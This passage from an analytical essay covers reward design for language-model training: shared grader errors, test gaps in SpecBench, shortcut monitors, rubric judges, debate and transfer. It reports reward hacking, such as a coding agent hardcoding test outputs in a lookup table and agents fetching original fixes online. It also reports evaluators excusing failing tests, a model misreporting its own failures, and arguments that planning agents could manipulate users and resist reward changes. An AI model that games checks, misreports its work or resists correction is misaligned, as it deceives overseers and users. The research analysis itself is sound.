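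Other measures compare models with people. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic tested Claude's choice of next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently.

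A model can't improve its result in such a comparison by rating its own work more generously, so *TasteVal* is better evidence of Claude's skill than Anthropic's estimate. But eight tasks are a small sample, and choosing experiments well is only one part of research. Anthropic's estimate covers far more of the company's work.

### Errors shared by writer and grader

The main objection to all these methods is that a grader may have the same misconceptions as the model it grades. It then approves the resulting mistakes, training makes them more common, and the trained model may become the next grader. Two graders that each miss 20% of mistakes will together miss 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same mistakes.

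DeepSeek's automatic labels could pass on errors in this way. If a single analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier can't recognize the flaw at all, every analysis will miss it, the proof will be labeled correct with a score of 1, and the next verifier will be trained to accept such proofs. The prover will then have an incentive to write them. DeepSeek's checks of the labels against expert judgment limit this risk for common flaws.

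There is good evidence that models are too lenient toward their own work. DeepSeek's prover and the Qwen model trained only to solve problems both approved too much of it. A model that approves everything isn't necessarily partial to itself, but Epoch AI found in November 2026 that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. The studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey also indicate that different models tend to make the same mistakes, so having another model judge the work solves only part of the problem.

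A separate grader isn't always better than self-evaluation. In the RISE experiments, the trained models judged their own solutions more accurately than GPT-4o did. Training on correct verdicts evidently mattered more than using a separate model. This favors graders trained on outside verdicts, whether or not they share weights with the policy, but only where such verdicts are available.

Developers can also test a grader before using it. *Reward Engine* (2026) notes that model judges are sensitive to the order and presentation of the answers they compare. Its method tests a reward on counterexamples, repairs it, checks that each repaired version still handles the earlier cases, and then freezes the final version. Xiaomi had an agent search its training environments for ways to cheat, closed the gaps it found, and repeated this until the agent found no more. Both methods catch only the problems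 that a person or model looks for.

Human audits can reveal errors that models share, if people can recognize them. If a grader wrongly approves 2% of outputs, a random sample of 150 approved outputs will include at least one such error about 95% of the time. For the same chance of including an error that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, the sample would have to be about 30,000, and it would still have to be random. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. This is a sensible way to find the worst known kinds of misconduct, but people will seldom see kinds that the monitoring system does not recognize.

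## Where verifiable rewards run out

Xiaomi uses its graders alongside test suites, and DeepSeek trained its verifier on mathematicians' scores. For a legal memo, a novel or a business strategy, comparable checks are weak, slow or missing, so developers have to reward something else.

### Degrees of verifiability

In Wei's verifier's law, verifiability is already a matter of degree. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen team on rewards for coding agents, rates a check on whether it is faithful, robust, and scalable. A perfect reward must also be faithful and robust. A check is scalable if it can be run as often as training needs.

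According to the Qwen team, most existing checks have only two of the three properties of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Language-model judges are scalable and faithful, but a stronger policy can exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust but far too slow. Part of the difficulty is that people often can't state everything they expect until they see a result that violates it.

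Training also requires a model to make many attempts that can be scored. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), calls a task "grindable" if many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel, from the same starting point, in a simulator that always behaves the same way. Patel's main example is computer use. Checking whether an agent ordered the right item is easy, yet models have improved at computer use more slowly than at coding. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand bots at its checkout. Developers can build copies of such websites, but this has so far taken a lot of labor. Patel concedes there are other causes, such as a shortage of good visual data in pretraining, so the slow progress only suggests that grindability matters.

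GRPO shows why grindability matters, because it compares attempts at the same task. Two attempts to found a company never face exactly the same market, so a difference in their results may come from the market rather than the decisions made.

Here is roughly where five tasks stand, each with a natural choice of check:

| Task and check | Scalability | Faithfulness | Robustness | Grindability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
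| Proof of a fixed formal statement, checked by Lean | High | High if the statement is right | High | High |
| Software project, checked by tests | High | Partial | Moderate | High, except for live services |
| Legal memo, graded by a lawyer | Low | Fairly high | Fairly high | High for the memo, none for the court case |
| Novel, judged by readers | Low | Depends on the reader | Moderate | High for the writing, low for the reading |
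| Ten-year strategy, judged by its results | Very low | High, but mixed with luck | Moderate | None |

These ratings would change with a different check. If a language model graded the memo, for example, scalability would rise and robustness would fall. Parts of a task can also be easier to check than the whole. A program can confirm that every case the memo cites exists, but a lawyer has to judge whether the argument holds. The court's ruling also depends on the judge and the other side.

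The strategy is hard to evaluate even with perfect measurement. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of success with a good plan and a 50% chance with a weaker one. A researcher would need about 390 companies following each plan for ten years to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Passing the tests without building the system

Software is in the middle of this range, and researchers have measured it well. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set coding agents 30 tasks, from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Agents could see a written specification and a set of tests, each of which exercised one feature. Hidden tests then combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test might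 need all three in one query. The specification said that users would combine features, and a reference program passed both sets of tests. The measure is

Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Anthropic's Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers organized its repeated attempts. Large gaps were more common on larger projects. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though the fit was loose (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

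The most blatant case was a C compiler by OpenAI's coding agent Codex (a newer product than the 2021 model of that name). The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, where its own "compiler" looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure discarded it because the lookup table scored higher. No training took place, so selection by visible score was enough to favor the table.

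Such exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not share the information they needed to work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad a use of the term, because combining features is also harder than implementing them one by one. Their experiment suggests both causes contribute. When they added combined tests to the visible set, the gap for the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been able to do the work but lacked the signal. But the gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed for several other tasks.

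In both cases, the visible tests overstate how well the program works. If those tests were the reward, training would reinforce the lookup table more strongly than the real compiler.

*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team trained coding agents with tests as the reward. The tasks came from real changes to public software, and the agent had to reproduce a fix. The team had already removed later versions of the code from each task's history and cut off network access where the task didn't need it. Agents still searched online for the original fix in some attempts. This happened in only 4.3% of attempts on the training tasks, but 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall.

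The team then added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including its commands and network use, and lowers the reward for known shortcuts. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent looked through new attempts for shortcuts that were not yet on the list. These are averages over three benchmarks, with the total added up from the other two rows:

| Result | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
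|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the tests would conclude that the monitor had made the model worse. But the monitor also classified which successes were clean, so a success that used a shortcut it missed would count as clean.

Some tasks were also faulty. Their instructions were a few words long or referred to private discussions, or their tests checked behavior missing from the instructions. Such faults were much more common among tasks that a model never solved, so when every attempt at a task fails, the test may need fixing rather than the policy. The Qwen team used an agent to filter out faulty tasks, and training on the rest improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

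A reward for an agent can be wrong even before anyone runs a test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a reward based on a summary of the agent's actions can credit work the agent never did. A check that uses saved web pages can also approve an answer that was right when the pages were saved but is now out of date.

### Rubrics and judges that try the product

Tests can't determine whether a web page looks good. A common substitute is a rubric reward, where a model checks the output against a written list of criteria. In the Qwen team's version, each page had a list of about 26 items covering function, content, appearance, layout and ease of use. The model judged the page from its code and screenshots.

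This worked well for ranking models. Over 671 tasks, the judge's ranking of eight models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 to 0.91. It worked much less well for single comparisons, where the judge agreed with people in only 34% to 41% of 15,698 match-ups. Ties may explain some of the disagreement. But reinforcement learning depends on such single comparisons, because a group contains only a few attempts at one task, too few for errors to cancel out as they can over hundreds of tasks.

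A rubric can also misdescribe what people want, even if the judge applies it correctly. If the reward is the share of 26 items that a page satisfies, an order form whose only fault is a dead "submit" button can score 25/26, or 96%, the same as a page whose only fault is a slightly crooked margin. Giving important items more weight helps, but someone has to choose the weights. A quality missing from the list adds nothing to the reward, so the policy can sacrifice it for a listed one. Kimi K2's rubrics, which favored confident answers over accurate hedging, had this kind of fault.

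During training, policies also learned to write longer and longer code, because length raised the score from a judge that only read code and looked at still images. The Qwen team replaced it with a judge that scores recordings of the page in use. A model plans a series of clicks, scrolls and keystrokes, and a program carries them out in a real browser. With this reward, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. Using the same judge to pick training examples from sets of four attempts raised a model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84.

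To grade entire software projects, the team had an agent write a checklist from the specification, inspect the code and run its own tests. Early versions often read the code without running it. Some repaired the program before grading it, and others excused failing tests by arguing that the program's behavior was acceptable. Better instructions raised the share of tasks on which the evaluator picked the best of up to four programs from 58% to 67%. Even more detailed instructions lowered it to 60%. The best model they tried, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 70%.

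The team then used such an evaluator to choose training examples:

| Training examples | Number | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.4 |
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.6 |
| Selection by the evaluator | 9,139 | 23.5 |
| All examples | 19,050 | 24.8 |

The evaluator added about two points, and doubling the number of unfiltered examples added three, so grading was useful here but far from essential. The evaluator's quality is also hard to judge, because the Qwen team compared its verdicts with each project's original tests, and *SpecBench* gives reason to doubt that tests are a complete standard.

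*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays useful as the policy improves, so developers have to keep improving the verifier too. The monitor experiment supports this, because the list of shortcuts had to grow during training. But the conclusion is based on checks with known gaps, whereas the proof checker Lean doesn't need to change as provers improve, except to fix bugs.

### A critic that looks for the worst flaw

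Checking a text or program against every item on a long list takes a lot of work. *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, 2025) instead trains a second model, the critic, to identify the flaw that the output most likely has. An outside validator then checks only for that flaw. The critic earns a reward if the flaw is real. Otherwise, the model that wrote the output earns one.

If a biography contains 100 factual claims and five are false, checking one claim at random finds an error 5% of the time. A critic that picks out a false claim 80% of the time finds errors 16 times as often with the same single check. In the paper's experiments, using a critic to choose what to check improved the accuracy of factual text and the correctness of code. It worked better than either checking everything or training on a learned reward model. A critic that kept learning also worked better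 than a fixed one.

The method still needs a validator, which can look up a date or run a program on an unusual input. But if the critic objects that a novel's ending feels unearned, no validator can easily check that. The writer can also learn to make mistakes that the critic overlooks. Because the reward is for having no provable flaw, the safest way to earn it is to write something short and cautious.

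### The probability of a reference answer

Many questions have a known answer that a program can't easily compare with the model's wording. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes VeriFree, which avoids the comparison. The policy writes its reasoning z for a question x, and training then computes how likely the policy would be to continue with the reference answer y\*:

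reward = π(y\* | x, z)

Suppose the policy would give the reference answer 80% of the time after one line of reasoning and 10% of the time after another. VeriFree would give the two lines of reasoning rewards of 0.8 and 0.1. An exact checker that compared a sampled answer with the key would give the same rewards on average, but each reward would be 0 or 1, depending on which answer was sampled. VeriFree removes that noise, and it matched or beat training with a verifier on general-knowledge and science benchmarks.

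The two rewards agree only if there is one right answer with one wording. If the key is "8 km" but the policy is more likely to write "8 kilometers", good reasoning gets a low reward. For long texts, the probability becomes too small to use. If each token of a 1,000-token memo had a probability of 50%, the whole memo would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities gives a usable number, but it measures how well the reasoning predicts one lawyer's wording. A better memo with a different structure would score badly, so this reward doesn't train the policy to surpass the reference.

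### What users say

The people who set a task usually know whether the result is good. The Qwen team collected about 125,000 records of the company's senior software engineers working with a coding assistant. A language model labeled each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neutral. For example, "No, revert it" is a rejection, while a new request right after the work can be implicit approval. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% were rejections and 3.5% were approvals.

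Giving rejected work less weight in fine-tuning helped or hurt depending on the weight. Average scores on three benchmarks were 41.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, 44.4% with a weight of 0.8 for rejected parts, 35.1% with a weight of 0.5, and 37.2% with those parts removed. Rejected work evidently contains much worth learning, such as how to read files and run commands, though the irregular pattern may be partly noise.

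The team did better with a method that can push the model away from rejected work. For each stretch of work that got a clear reaction, it computes

r = log( probability now / probability in the reference model )

Training then raises r for approved stretches and lowers it for rejected ones. Scores rose from 54.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 59.8% on a program-repair benchmark, and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal one.

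*The Verification Horizon* calls user feedback both the most faithful signal and a relatively robust one, because users judge by what is useful to them. Its experiment doesn't test robustness. The model learned from stored conversations, so it couldn't find out which replies make a user approve of bad work. The users were also experts who could tell when a program was wrong. A client who hires a lawyer because they don't know the law may be pleased with a confident memo even if its argument would lose the case.

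### Rewards from the world

David Silver, the first author of *Reward is enough*, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed a broader source of reward in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to learn mostly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world. An agent that helps someone get fit could earn reward from heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and one that teaches Spanish could earn it from exam results. A network would select and combine the measurements to suit the user's goal, and would be corrected over time based on the user's satisfaction.

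A heart-rate monitor has an advantage over a model judge because its reading isn't affected by a language model's misconceptions or by eloquent writing. But measurements like this are still proxies. Someone can raise a step count by shaking the device, and a student can do well in an exam by memorizing likely questions.

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that the proposal is dangerous when agents are good at planning. Such an agent could find that deceiving or pressuring people raises its reward more than serving them does. Correcting the reward with user satisfaction doesn't remove the problem, because the agent can then manipulate the user's feedback. It would also have a reason to prevent changes to the reward, since a changed reward would lead to less of what it currently pursues.

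Silver and Sutton expect that if an agent's behavior starts to worry people, they can gradually adjust the reward before much harm occurs. This is plausible for agents whose mistakes are visible and reversible, but it is a weak defense against the agents Byrnes is concerned with, which can foresee the correction. His objection assumes that training produces an agent that pursues its reward or something close to it. Turner's argument that reward need not become a policy's goal is a reason to doubt that assumption, though the experiments with o3 suggest that reinforcement learning can move models toward pursuing reward.

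Time is a more ordinary difficulty. Patel asks how to train a model to build a business, win court cases or help a candidate win an election. Each result can take months or years, and the developer can't rerun the same election a thousand times with small changes to see which decision mattered. Current training methods need a huge number of examples, so Patel thinks such tasks require models that learn much more from each example.

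Patel suggests two ways to train a model on work that lacks verifiable rewards. The first is to let a model work on a real project for a week, then train the original model to match the predictions of the experienced copy, which has the whole week in its context. This gives a learning signal for every token and needs no verifier for the individual steps. But in Patel's scenario a user first approves or rejects the week's work, so the method keeps all the weaknesses of user feedback. The second is to have the model build a simulation of its workplace and practice there. The program EfficientZero learned Atari games this way from two hours of play, simulating dozens of games for each real step. A court or market would be much harder to simulate accurately, and a policy could learn to exploit any error in the simulation. Patel calls the idea speculative.

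### Debate as an aid to human judgment

A person who can't judge a long argument may still be able to judge a small part of it. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two copies of a model to argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, with the reward going to the winner. They hoped that lying in such a debate would be harder than exposing a lie.

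Suppose one side defends a calculation with about a million steps. It has to state the result at the halfway point, and its opponent chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after 20 rounds a single step is left that the judge can check. If the calculation contains an error and the opponent always picks a half that contains one, that last step will be wrong and the judge will see the error.

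The theoretical claim comes from an analogy with computational complexity. A judge with limited time who hears from only one side can settle questions whose answers have a short proof, the class called NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. The claim requires perfect play, a judge who makes no mistake on the last step, and an honest debater who knows where the error in the other side's argument is. A dishonest debater might build an argument so complicated that nobody can find the faulty step, even though everyone can see that the conclusion is doubtful.

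Debate has had its clearest experimental success on questions that a quotation can settle. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), models debated questions about a story that the judges could not read, and a program verified the debaters' quotations. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested more kinds of questions, with weaker models as judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics and logic.

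Debate works fairly well for evaluating a legal memo, because an opposing debater can cite a case that the memo ignores. It doesn't work as well for a novel, because no single sentence settles whether the novel is good. Debate about a ten-year strategy can expose a false figure or a contradiction, but the debaters know no more than anyone else about how competitors will act in year eight.

### Whether skill carries over to tasks that are hard to check

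Developers would hardly need these substitutes if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to everything else. Patel says the main bet of the AI laboratories is that a model trained on millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of environments will learn to plan, recover from errors and deal with ambiguity in general. This bet assumes that premise 4 holds on the largest possible scale.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in June 2026 that performance on hard-to-check work will plateau at a lower level, which would happen if most of the gain from checked rewards is specific to the tasks that provide them. Patel regards the question as open but sees a discouraging sign in Amodei's remark that models trained on short contexts may get worse when people use them with longer ones. If skill doesn't carry over even from short tasks to long ones, it may not carry over from office tasks to running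 a company. Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, takes the other side. Todd argues that people confuse being worse at something with not improving, and that models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. Checking such tasks takes longer, but the usual training methods still work, and some skill carries over as well. The examples come from many fields:

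- On a set of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, models' ratings have moved steadily closer to those of experts. If the trend continues, they will match the experts in the first half of 2028.
- On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.
- AI wrote more than a quarter of the text in about 20% of books as of 2026, and these books earn about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023.

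These examples are strong evidence against the claim that models improve only at mathematics and code. They are weaker evidence about tasks that nobody can check, since someone had to find a way to score every example. The philosophy benchmark measures agreement with experts, so it can't show whether a model reasons better than they do. The sales figures imply that an average book with a lot of AI text earns less than half as much as other books. None of the examples shows whether the improvement came from transfer or from direct training. A model may have become better at legal work because its developer trained it on that work, with lawyers' rubrics as the reward.

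The Remote Labor Index is a broader test, made up of 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human graders decide whether a client would find the AI's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% thirteen months later, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reached about 21%.

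A sixteenfold rise in about a year supports Todd's view. If there is a lower plateau for this kind of work, models had not visibly reached it by November 2026. However, a freelance project has a written brief and a finished product that a stranger can evaluate, so it is much closer to the software project in the table of five tasks than to the ten-year strategy.

For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. It graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task to a model. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the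 models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch's graphics.

Ord's view predicts this pattern, but Todd expects it too, as a lag. Epoch had also removed one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing that task lowers the average and hides some of the progress.

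According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor in October, while Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Yet the two models were about equal on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks.

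The 17-point difference on open-ended work between two models with equal benchmark results suggests that skill on easily graded tasks doesn't carry over automatically. Something else in their training seems to matter a lot, perhaps better graders or more data from real work. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable's rise from 65% to 82% in a few weeks also suggests that no general ceiling is close.

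Neither benchmark shows how much of the progress is transfer from checkable tasks. To measure that, a developer would have to train one copy of a model on checkable tasks alone, leave another copy without that training, and have people grade both copies' memos, stories and plans without knowing which copy wrote them. This experiment still wouldn't show whether the ten-year strategy would work, because the graders could judge only whether it looked good.
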